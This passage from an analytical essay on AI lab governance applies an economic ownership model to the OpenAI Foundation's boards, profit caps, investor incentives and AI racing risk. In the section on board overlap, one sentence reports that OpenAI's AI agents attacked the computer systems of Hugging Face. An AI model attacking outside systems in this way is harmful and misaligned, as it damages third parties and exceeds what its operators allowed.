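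Weiss doubts that such structures change what startups do, or that the benefit is worth the capital and talent they may drive away. The structures haven't kept OpenAI or Anthropic from attracting capital. OpenAI has raised well over $100 billion this year, and Anthropic, according to Deutscher, hopes for a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sells shares to the public. This is compatible with Weiss's argument, since Weiss accepts that a few elite startups can withstand drawbacks that the typical one can't. OpenAI also gave up its original profit caps, reportedly to satisfy investors.

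The more serious doubt is whether the structures work. Investors usually pay in instalments, so a lab that is running out of money has to please them to get the next one. Large technology companies supply computing power that the lab would struggle to replace, and founders can threaten to leave. Weiss's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later.

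Even a perfectly public-spirited board may give in to an investor, as Weiss shows with an example. A lab's first product would benefit society by 5 on balance, or by 15 with an added safety feature that makes it slightly less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the lab releases the product at once. Society would get nothing if the lab closed, so the board releases the product without the feature, and society loses 10. If the product would instead do net harm of 5 without the feature and net good of 5 with it, the board would let the lab close, and society would lose the potential benefit of 5.

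Carrying out the threat in this example would destroy the investor's own investment over a small loss of profit, so the threat is not very credible. It would be even weaker in a lab with two dozen investors. Besley and Ghatak would also expect the two sides to strike a deal, since the feature is worth far more to the board than it costs the investor, and the board could pay for it. Weiss's argument is strongest when the board has no money of its own and depends on one supplier, as was often the case in early AI labs.

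Weiss also questions whether outsiders are competent to judge. A board that knows less than the founders about the technology may block a harmless product because it distrusts their motives. How much this matters depends on the product. Losing control of an AI system for nuclear missiles would obviously be a catastrophe, so the hard question is technical and the founders may answer it best. A music recommender uses simple technology, but its effects on culture are hard to foresee. The Besley-Ghatak model leaves out the possibility that a nonprofit cares most about safety but is worse at recognising it, because the model assumes that both parties can see how much of the public good the project produces.

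### Does the nonprofit care most?

The result favours the nonprofit only if θN, its valuation of the public good, is higher than the investor's. The nonprofit's mission alone doesn't guarantee this, because its directors make the decisions, and they may care more or less about the mission than the charter requires.

Suppose the mission in the numerical example still implies a valuation of 5, but the board invests and bargains as if each unit of the public good were worth only 3 to the nonprofit, or only 1. Everything else stays the same. The table applies Besley and Ghatak's formulas to these invented numbers and measures joint surplus by the mission's valuation of 5 in every case.

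| Valuation the board acts on | Joint surplus if the nonprofit owns | Joint surplus if the investor owns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 43 |
| 3 | 43 | 35 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 |

If the board cares no more than the investor, ownership makes no difference, because the nonprofit no longer pays the investor to stay and each side invests very little. A half-hearted board with control does about as well as a committed board without it (both come to roughly 43). In this example, choosing the right directors matters at least as much as giving the nonprofit ownership.

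One reason the OpenAI Foundation's directors might act on a lower valuation than its mission implies is that nearly all of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. If the directors delay a product for safety's sake, they may reduce the money available for medical research and the Foundation's other causes. They could therefore side with the shareholders for entirely charitable reasons. In 2025 the Foundation gave away about $41 million, a tiny fraction of its $167 billion in shares and share rights, so the conflict will grow if it starts to spend on the scale it can now afford.

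### Nearly the same people on both boards

The directors' other duties are a more direct problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site by critics of the reorganisation, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The other two are Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Taylor chairs both boards, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July 2026, sit on both.

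These nine people owe their duty to the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must balance the mission against the shareholders' interests. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's board for neglecting safety, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own dismissal. In the model, the nonprofit and the investor are separate parties who bargain with each other, but here most of the people bargaining for the nonprofit also have duties to the shareholders.

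The critics also point to private interests. They list OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These interests give some of the people in charge a reason to favour OpenAI's growth that is unrelated to its mission, though they don't show that anyone made a bad decision.

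OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Weiss's point about competence gives the overlap some support, since directors on the company's board learn things that a separate board might never hear. But they would probably learn most of this as observers, without taking on a duty to shareholders.

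Christiano's appointment in September 2026 follows that pattern. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joins its board and its safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

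The critics call Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, because OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required a second director who served only the Foundation, and he joined about six weeks before the deadline. They also suspect the appointment was a public relations move, because OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) mentions a different complaint, that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation.

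The Foundation answers that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano seems to be one. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that he thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI had to appoint somebody, but that doesn't make him a poor choice. The critics' point about numbers is harder to answer, since two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the rest. Christiano's influence will depend mostly on the safety committee, which according to Jordan News has the final say over releasing new models.

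### Investors and staff who share the mission

The comparison also depends on how much the investor cares about the mission. Anthropic's early funding came partly from people known to be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a round of $124 million in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led one of $580 million in 2022. If the investor's valuation in the numerical example rises from 1 to 3 while the nonprofit's board remains fully committed at 5, the advantage of nonprofit ownership falls from 12 to 8. The advantage disappears when the investor's valuation reaches 5, and above 5 the investor should be the owner.

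Later investors are different. Large technology companies now provide much of the industry's capital, and Google and Salesforce took part in Anthropic's 2023 round. These companies often want something other than a financial return. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. The strategic goals include early access to technology and more demand for the investor's own products. These are private benefits, so pursuing them isn't evidence of concern for the mission.

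Staff may care more about safety than anyone else does. One of Anthropic's founders has said they left OpenAI because of concerns about its direction. Researchers also supply much of the effort that no contract can cover. If they valued safety most and also made the most important investment, both the older rule and the Besley-Ghatak result would imply that they should own the lab. But their motives are mixed, since many hold shares worth a great deal. At OpenAI those shares carry no right to choose the directors, so employees who disagree with the board can do little except argue or threaten to leave.

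## Private returns, profit caps and a nonprofit without money

So far the investor has gained only because it cared a little about the public good and because the nonprofit paid it to stay. Most investors in AI labs want earnings, and a lab's work usually produces revenue along with any public benefit. Besley and Ghatak extend their model first to an investor that does not care about the public good, and then to work that also makes money. Both extensions strengthen the investor's claim to ownership.

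### An investor who wants only money

Suppose the investor places no value on the public good, and finishing the project costs its owner a small sum after both sides have invested. If the investor owned the project and fell out with the nonprofit, it would abandon the project, because it would gain nothing from paying to finish it, and the nonprofit would also get nothing. Besley and Ghatak point out that investor ownership is then formally the same as joint ownership, in which a breakdown also leaves both parties with nothing.

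Besley and Ghatak conclude in Proposition 3 that a party with no interest in the good should own the project only if its investment is sufficiently more important than the other party's. Otherwise the party that values the good should own it.

In the numerical example, suppose the nonprofit's valuation stays at 5 and the investor's falls from 1 to 0. If the nonprofit owns the project, its marginal reward is 5. The investor's is 1.25, because half of each unit it adds would be lost if it left, and it gets half of what that lost part is worth to the nonprofit. If the investor owns the project, each side has a marginal reward of 2.5. Joint surplus, leaving out the small cost of finishing, is 35.9 under nonprofit ownership and 37.5 under investor ownership. The investor should therefore own the project if a dollar from it achieves at least as much as 80 cents from the nonprofit. When the investor's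 valuation was 1, joint surplus was higher under nonprofit ownership, at 55 compared with 43. An indifferent investor is the better owner because it really would walk away, so the nonprofit has to pay for everything the investor contributes.

Besley and Ghatak conclude that only a firm's technical expertise can justify for-profit ownership in this case. Their example is the Private Finance Initiative, under which Britain transferred public hospitals to private owners. They say supporters of the policy argued that private firms had better access to capital, which seems a different and weaker reason. A government can secure capital through a contract, so the theory gives it no reason to transfer ownership of a hospital in exchange.

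The threat to walk away is also less plausible in an AI lab, because an investor who took over a lab with millions of paying customers would keep it running for the revenue.

### When the same work also earns revenue

Besley and Ghatak again use a school as their example of mixed returns. Finding a cheaper way to run it saves money, which is a private gain, but may also change the quality of the teaching, which is a public good. They give the public benefit of an investment a weight of α and the private return a weight of 1 − α.

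Suppose only the investor can invest. By spending x it produces m(x) units of the public good and r(x) of private return, each multiplied by its weight. Let m′ and r′ be what the last dollar adds to each. The paper's appendix gives the conditions that determine spending, which look like this for a nonprofit and an investor (with the technology parameter set to 1):

- Ideal: α(θN + θI)m′ + (1 − α)r′ = 1
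- Investor owns: αθI m′ + (1 − α)r′ = 1
- Nonprofit owns: α[½(1 − λ)θN + ½(1 + λ)θI]m′ + ½(1 − λ)(1 − α)r′ = 1

The left side of each line is the gain from the last dollar spent, so spending stops when this gain falls to one dollar. An investor who owns the project keeps the whole private return. If the nonprofit owns it, the nonprofit could keep a share λ of that return even if the investor left, so the investor can bargain only over the rest and gets half of it.

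With the example's usual values (θN = 5, θI = 1, λ = ½) and the same square-root form for both kinds of return, the investor's marginal reward as owner is α + (1 − α) = 1. Under nonprofit ownership it is 2α + ¼(1 − α) = 0.25 + 1.75α. This exceeds 1, and the nonprofit should therefore own the project, only if α exceeds 3/7.

| Public-good share (α) | Investor's marginal reward if it owns | Its reward if the nonprofit owns | Joint surplus if the investor owns | Joint surplus if the nonprofit owns |
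|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 3/7 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.56 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 20 |

This is a numerical example of Proposition 4. If the public part is important enough, the party with the higher valuation should own the project even though it doesn't invest. Otherwise the investor should own it.

A threshold of 3/7 is harder to meet than it sounds, because α counts units, and the two parties together value a unit of the public good at 6 and a unit of private return at 1. At the threshold, the public benefit is worth four and a half times the private return, and this ratio stays the same whatever each private unit is worth. So if an investor's engineering work raised a lab's earnings by $1 billion, sole nonprofit control would be better only if the two parties valued the resulting public benefit at more than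 $4.5 billion.

A shared veto has a lower threshold: it beats investor ownership once the public benefit is worth one and a half times the private return. It gives the investor half of the whole joint value, a marginal reward of 0.5 + 2.5α, which is always more than the investor gets under nonprofit ownership.

Besley and Ghatak cite the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1997 as evidence. Governments that delegated work tended to choose NGOs for social services, where commitment matters and performance is hard to monitor. They chose for-profit contractors for infrastructure, where the main concern was cost, as with road maintenance in Brazil and ports in Malaysia. This pattern fits Proposition 4 reasonably well, though it shows what governments preferred, not whether the arrangements worked. An AI lab seems to belong in both categories, since it sells a service at scale and its care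 over safety is hard to monitor.

### Benefits that an owner can withhold

A lab's output can be partly private because it earns revenue, and also because its owner may be able to withhold some of the public benefit, for instance by keeping safety research secret. Francesconi and Muthoo (2006) call such goods impure and study them in *Control Rights in Public-Private Partnerships*, an earlier version of their article on complex partnerships. Let e be the share of the benefit that the other party loses if bargaining fails and the owner shuts that party out. (They write α for this share, but it runs in the opposite direction from Besley and Ghatak's α.) A pure public good has e = 0 and a pure private good has e = 1.

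If only the investor can invest and the nonprofit cares more, Francesconi and Muthoo find that the investor should have control when

e > (θN/θI − 1)(1 − λ) / (θN/θI + λ)

In the numerical example, the right side is 4 × ½ ÷ 5.5 = 4/11, so the nonprofit should give up sole control once an owner could withhold more than about 36% of the benefit. The threshold is higher for a nonprofit that cares more, but it cannot exceed 1 − λ. With a spillover of one half, an investor who could withhold more than half the benefit should own the project however much the nonprofit cares.

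Francesconi and Muthoo apply this to publicly funded research. Until 1980 the American government could claim the royalties on inventions it had paid for, and since then universities have been able to keep the rights. Francesconi and Muthoo consider the change consistent with Besley and Ghatak if universities care more than the government about the benefits of their inventions. But when a university sells exclusive licences, fewer people can use the result, and the government has a stronger claim to the rights as the investor. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit has a better case for controlling a lab that publishes its safety research than for controlling one that keeps it secret.

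When both parties can invest, it may be best to divide the decisions between them. Francesconi and Muthoo find this when the two investments are of similar importance and the good is very impure, and the party that cares less should then get the larger share. In the numerical example with a completely private benefit (e = 1), the best division gives the investor about 57% of the authority. Joint surplus is then 57, compared with 55 under sole investor control and 54 under sole nonprofit control. The investor gets more authority because it needs encouragement to invest, while the nonprofit would invest a good deal anyway.

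### A nonprofit that cannot pay

A nonprofit could easily claim to value safer AI at a hundred times a lab's earnings. In the model, a high valuation encourages the investor only because a nonprofit that values the work more also pays more. Besley and Ghatak assume in their school example that the NGO "has cash", and in their general model they place no limit on what either party can pay.

In the earlier case of a pure public good, where only the investor can invest, nonprofit ownership produces a joint surplus of 20 instead of 11, but this depends on the nonprofit paying the investor. The investor adds 4 units, 2 of which would be lost if it left, and the nonprofit pays 2 for each of those, or 4 in total.

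Now suppose the nonprofit has no money. Once the investor has done the work, it will carry on without payment because it still gains a little from the finished project. The investor foresees this, so it spends only what its own benefit justifies, which is 1. Joint surplus is then 11, and the nonprofit's ownership brings no benefit.

Having a little money doesn't help either:

| The most the nonprofit can pay | Investor spends | Joint surplus |
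|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 20 |

An investor who spent only 1 could already demand a payment of 2. A nonprofit with 2 or less hands over its money and gets no extra work in return.

The shared veto, which seemed the best arrangement when only the investor could invest, requires an even larger payment. Its joint surplus is 27 if the nonprofit can pay 12, but without money it also yields 11. If the nonprofit can contribute effort but can't pay, each party invests according to its own valuation, as under common ownership, and joint surplus is 46 whoever owns the project.

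A nonprofit can't easily borrow the money, because its return from the project is fewer accidents or better-taught children, which it can't use to repay a bank. OpenAI's nonprofit was in roughly this position. At the start of 2025 it had $14 million, about a thousandth of what Microsoft had promised to invest, so it could not have paid Microsoft in cash for anything important.

### Paying with future profits

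A nonprofit that controls a lab can offer an investor a share of the lab's future earnings. A court can check earnings more easily than safety, so the parties can agree on the share before anyone invests. That way, the investor doesn't have to bargain for that part of its reward afterwards.

With profit rights alone, a nonprofit owner can at best get as much investment as the investor would have made as owner. An investor who owns the project already keeps all the revenue from its work. A nonprofit owner can give the investor a stronger incentive only by paying it more than that revenue, which is impossible if the nonprofit has no other money. In the mixed example above, the payment the model requires exceeds the revenue whenever α is above 3/7, which is exactly when nonprofit ownership was supposed to be better.

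That may still be a good bargain for the nonprofit. It keeps control and gives up income, and investment is no lower than it would be if the investor owned the lab. To do better, the nonprofit needs money from somewhere else, such as donations or revenue from work other people did.

Profit rights are also worth less when the owner may decide not to pursue profit. A nonprofit could give its models away or hold a product back for a year, and investors would earn less as a result. Investors who foresee this will ask for a larger share of the profits or for some control.

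### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's solution was to sell rights to a capped share of profits. When it created its capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It also capped employees' returns and let only directors without a financial stake vote on payouts.

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they would be taking less risk. Weiss cites a rumour that the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was 20 times the investment, or $20 billion. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects what outsiders could find out, mentions reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap would double in about four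 years, and a cap of 100 times would rise to more than 600 times after ten years.

Microsoft also obtained some control. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, major decisions, including changes to the company's structure and payouts to partners, needed the approval of investors who had supplied most of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it had a veto. On those matters OpenAI had something like joint ownership, and the nonprofit had less control than its power over the board suggests.

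OpenAI removed the profit caps in its October 2025 reorganisation. In a letter that May, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Sam Altman had explained that the structure made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate the field. Investors had also pressed for the change. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. Weiss describes the removal somewhat cautiously because critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

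How much the nonprofit lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplified illustration, suppose all the caps together came to $1 trillion and the nonprofit received nothing until investors had reached them. Compare this with a plain 26% shareholding, ignoring dilution and the Foundation's rights to further shares:

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
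|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | $0 | $0.21 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI does fairly well and loses if it does spectacularly well. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the spectacular cases matter most, because most of OpenAI's expected profit lies above $1 trillion. He quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which says the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows. OpenAI said in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. If that is right, a 26% stake is a poor exchange. But if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the shares could be worth more than the old claim.

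### When a cap reduces investment

A cap affects an investor's decision only if the investor thinks returns might reach it. Suppose two projects each cost $1 million. The safer one has a 20% chance of returning ten times the money, and the long shot has a 1% chance of returning 200 times. Without a cap, both have an expected return of $2 million. A cap of 100 times doesn't change the safer project's expected return but cuts the long shot's to $1 million, so the investor only breaks even on average. With a cap of 20 times, the long shot's expected return would be $200,000, and nobody would fund it for profit. This is a good reason to give the earliest investors the highest caps, as OpenAI did.

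Effort responds to a cap in a similar way. In the mixed example with α = ½, suppose the nonprofit has control and a contract gives the investor all the revenue up to a cap, with the rest going to the nonprofit. With no cap, the investor spends 1 and earns revenue of 1, for a joint surplus of 6. A cap above 1 changes nothing. If the cap is 0.8, the investor stops once revenue reaches 0.8, having spent 0.64, and joint surplus falls to about 5. At a cap of 0.5 or below, the investor spends only the 0.25 that its own interest in the public good justifies, and joint surplus is 3.25. Lowering the cap below 0.5, even to zero, takes money from the investor without reducing its effort.

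A cap set as a multiple of cash invested has another drawback. An investor can raise its limit by putting in more money, but not by having its engineers work harder. An investor that expects to reach the cap therefore has a reason to contribute more cash and less effort, even though the contract can't secure effort.

The nonprofit might then agree to raise the cap to keep the investor interested. In the model, this is another payment to a partner whose withdrawal would hurt the project. The reported 20% annual increases and the later removal of the cap are consistent with this, but OpenAI's need for new cash is a simpler explanation.

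The cap on Microsoft's first investment probably had little effect on the company's effort. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court documents reported by GeekWire. She expected Microsoft to make its real money from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which the cap didn't cover. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the roughly $13 billion invested, far below either 100 or 20 times.

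Weiss argues that a profit cap works poorly on investors who also profit in other ways, as large technology companies often do. OpenAI and Microsoft have since agreed to limit one of those ways, revenue sharing. Outlook Business cites a report that they will cap their total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion, which may make OpenAI more attractive to other investors. Unlike the old profit cap, which was meant to leave more money for the nonprofit, this one leaves more for shareholders.

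OpenAI also hoped that capped investors would put less pressure on it to choose profit over safety. Weiss doubts this and gives an example. A company worth $100 million has two equal shareholders, and its managers propose a safety feature with an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An uncapped shareholder expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. A shareholder with a cap of $50 million can't benefit from the rise but would suffer from the fall, and so expects to lose $2.5 million and opposes it. A shareholder with a cap of $5 million would be indifferent, and one with a cap of $500 million would support it.

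The example depends on a safety feature that makes the company's value less certain, but many safety measures make it more certain, as insurance does. Suppose the company has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $80 million without the feature, and would be worth $98 million for certain with it. The uncapped shareholder would lose $1 million on average and oppose the feature. The shareholder with a $50 million cap would gain $4 million on average, because the feature protects against the bad outcome and the cap already prevented most of the gain from the good one. A cap near the expected payout makes investors avoid financial risk, which helps safety only when the safer choice is also less risky financially.

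### Does its stake make the Foundation a profit-seeker?

The model requires that the party that cares more about the project be able to pay, and the Foundation now can. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It could sell shares, or offer them to a partner whose work it wanted, and keep its power to appoint the company's directors.

The objection is that the Foundation now loses money whenever the other shareholders do. If a delay for safety's sake cost shareholders $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% share of the loss would be $2.6 billion, more than sixty times what it gave away in 2025. Critics can also point to how little the nonprofit did before it became rich. The Next Web reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said under cross-examination that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. He also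 could not name any grants or research it had produced, although the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists about $41 million in grants.

On the other view, the Foundation wants money only for what it can do with it. It has no owners to enrich, and according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a report by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, its spokesperson says the stake will support the mission of making AI benefit everyone. The same report says the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has already paid out several hundred million. Besley and Ghatak's nonprofit also cares about both money and the public good, since otherwise it would pay any price the investor asked. The Foundation can therefore have a financial interest and still be the keener party, as long as it cares more about the public good than the investors do.

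The old cap could also have given the nonprofit a profit motive. While the company's payouts stayed below the investors' limits, the nonprofit had little to lose from a delay that cost the company $10 billion. Above those limits, the nonprofit would have borne the whole loss and the investors none of it, so the cap would have moved the profit motive from the investors to the body that controlled the lab. With ordinary shares, the Foundation bears about a quarter of the loss in either case. I think its stake is a conflict of interest, but a smaller one than the nonprofit would have faced under the cap if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale its founders imagined.

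## Disagreement over how to build, and harm to outsiders

So far the nonprofit and the investor have wanted the same project and differed only in how much they wanted it, but they may also disagree about the project itself. A nonprofit might hold back a finished model for six more months of testing when its investor would release it now, or publish research that the investor thinks criminals will use. Besley and Ghatak call such differences "ideology". Their examples include the religious content of a school's lessons and the place of family planning in a health programme.

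In Besley and Ghatak's Proposition 6, the owner chooses the design after both parties have invested, and no contract can settle the choice beforehand. The owner picks the version it likes best, and the other party values each unit of the good at a fraction q of what it would be worth in that party's own preferred version. The two agree completely if q is 1, and a project built the owner's way is worth nothing to the other party if q is 0.

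Release timing gives a rough idea of what q means. Suppose a new model will be useful for two years before a better one replaces it, and the nonprofit spends the first six months testing it. An investor who thinks the tests are pointless loses a quarter of the benefit, so q is 0.75. Disputes over openness could push q much lower, because someone who believes a published model will help people build weapons may see little good in it.

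### When disagreement changes the investor's effort

Disagreement doesn't affect the owner's incentive to invest, since the owner gets the design it wants. It weakens the other party's. With the running example's usual values (θN = 5, θI = 1, λ = ½), Besley and Ghatak's formula gives the investor this marginal reward under nonprofit ownership:

½(1 + λ) × qθI + ½(1 − λ) × θN = 0.75q + 1.25

The investor's reward is 1 when it is the owner, so it invests more when the nonprofit owns the project, even if q is 0. In that case the investor would get nothing from the project itself, but the nonprofit would still pay it to stay.

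In this example, disagreement strengthens the case for nonprofit control. When q falls from 1 to ½, joint surplus falls from 55 to 45 under nonprofit ownership and from 43 to 16 under investor ownership. An investor owner would build a version that the nonprofit, which cares more about the project, values only half as much as its own.

Even a small disagreement can make the investor work less under nonprofit ownership than it would as owner if the nonprofit cares only slightly more than the investor and most of each party's work would stay in the project after that party left. With valuations of 1.2 and 1 and a spillover of 0.8, the investor's reward under nonprofit ownership is 0.9q + 0.12. With complete agreement (q = 1), the reward is 1.02, barely more than the investor gets as owner. Once q drops below about 0.98, the investor puts in less effort than it would as owner. In the release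 example, a testing delay of little more than two weeks would lower q that far.

| Nonprofit's valuation (investor's is 1) | Spillover | Investor's reward if the nonprofit owns | Lowest q at which it invests as much as it would as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75q + 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9q + 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.75q + 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9q + 0.12 | 0.98 |

The formula implies that the investor's effort is safe from any amount of disagreement only if the nonprofit cares at least 2/(1 − λ) times as much as the investor does. That is four times as much when the spillover λ is 0.5, and ten times when it is 0.8.

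Less effort from the investor doesn't by itself make the investor the better owner. In the last row of the table, where q is ½ and both parties can invest, joint surplus is still slightly higher under the nonprofit (4.3 compared with 3.8). The investor should take over only if its dollar achieves at least about 1.7 times as much as the nonprofit's. But if only the investor can invest, it should own the project once q falls below about 0.97.

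The result is therefore fragile when the parties value the project about equally and most of what they contribute stays in it. Both conditions seem plausible for some AI labs. Some early investors in Anthropic cared about catastrophic risk for its own sake, and much of what a partner's engineers add ends up in code that remains when they leave. The case for nonprofit control is weaker when an investor shares the mission but disagrees about how to pursue it than when the investor cares much less about the mission.

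Besley and Ghatak's formulas leave the design out of the final bargain, so an owner builds its own version even if the other side would pay a lot for a different one. This simplification matters because the parties could bargain over a release date, for example. If an investor owned the lab and the nonprofit could pay it to build the nonprofit's version, the investor's reward would be 3 − 2q with the usual values. At q = ½ that is 2, more than the 1.6 it would get under nonprofit ownership. At q = 0, investor ownership would also give a slightly higher joint surplus, 38 compared with 36. These results assume that the nonprofit can afford the design it wants.

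Strong disagreement may also prevent a partnership from forming. Besley and Ghatak cite case studies in which governments and NGOs worked together to provide relief or deliver farm supplies but clashed when the NGOs campaigned for land reform or higher wages.

### Gains to two parties and harm to everyone else

Joint surplus does not include the effects on outsiders. According to Besley and Ghatak, whether outsiders gain from an NGO's involvement depends on how well the government represents them. The NGO is most likely to help if the government undervalues the good, for instance because it neglects groups without political influence. If the government already reflects the public interest fairly well, "overzealous" NGOs may cause too much of the good to be produced.

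An AI lab's investors may ignore people who will never be customers, and its nonprofit may rush to build powerful AI because it is so convinced that the technology will cure diseases.

Suppose the units in the running example are improvements in what the lab's models can do, and each one also harms outsiders by an amount that neither party counts. The nonprofit's control produces 14 units, joint ownership 12 and investor control 10. Subtracting the harm from joint surplus gives the following:

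| Harm to outsiders per unit | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 54 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 42 | 33 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | −15 | −6 | −7 |

Nonprofit ownership does well in the model because both sides invest more under it. Once the harm to outsiders is large enough, that extra investment becomes the problem. At a harm of 5, each unit is still worth 1 to society after subtracting the damage, so a project of 4 units would be worth having, but all three arrangements produce far more. A cautious nonprofit might not want the extra investment that is the theory's reason for putting it in charge.

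*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster work can harm outsiders by leaving less time for safety research at each level of capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the problem with a numerical example in which three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at one would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and keeps the whole advantage of arriving early.

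In Gan's main scenario, the three labs put half their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The research spending that maximises the labs' combined payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario, so the difference between the two risks is more informative than their absolute level. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the same kind of rule lowers it to about 4%. Even that rule includes only the labs' own losses, not everyone else's. The joint surplus within a single lab covers fewer parties still, since it includes only the nonprofit and its investor.

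More investment doesn't always increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms are competing. With few competitors, extra resources may let firms spend more on safety as well as capability, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If an investor's engineers mainly make models safer, getting more effort from them also helps outsiders.

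### Outsiders can also lose from waiting

A lab that delays a useful model deprives its customers of the benefit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a single firm's timing is right for society. The firm can release a model immediately, or test it first and release it later if the test finds nothing wrong. A safe model earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit C. An unsafe one causes harm D, of which the firm bears only L. The firm's timing matches society's interest exactly when its share of the harm, L/D, equals its share of the benefit, 1/(1 + C).

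Suppose consumers gain 3, an unsafe model does harm of 40, and the firm has to pay only 4 of that. Testing catches 80% of unsafe models, and the later period matters as much as the first. The formulas then give these choices:

| | Release at once if the chance that the model is unsafe is below | Never release if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Firm liable for 4 | 24% | 56% |
| Best for society | 11% | 33% |
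| Firm liable for 10 | 11% | 33% |

Between the two limits, testing first is best. With a liability of 4, the firm would release a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe, although testing it first would be better for society. A liability of 10 corrects this, while a liability of 20 would make the firm too cautious. A nonprofit that owned the lab and weighed everyone's gains and losses would choose the right limits without any liability rule. This partly answers the worry about overinvestment, because whoever controls the lab also decides what happens to the work once it exists.

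### Speed against safety

So far, investments in the model have differed only in size. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, consider two kinds of effort, one of them harmful, in asking whether a government should run a service such as a prison itself or hire a private contractor. The person who runs the prison can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality. No contract covers either kind of idea, so the prison's owner must approve any idea before it is used.

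A contractor who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. The contractor keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage from the cuts, and so cuts too much. To profit from an improvement in quality, the contractor has to sell it to the government and gets only half its value. A public manager needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. The manager therefore has to take the damage into account, but receives at most half of the net gain from any idea, and less if the government could replace the manager and keep part of the idea. Public ownership stops the excessive cost-cutting, but the manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

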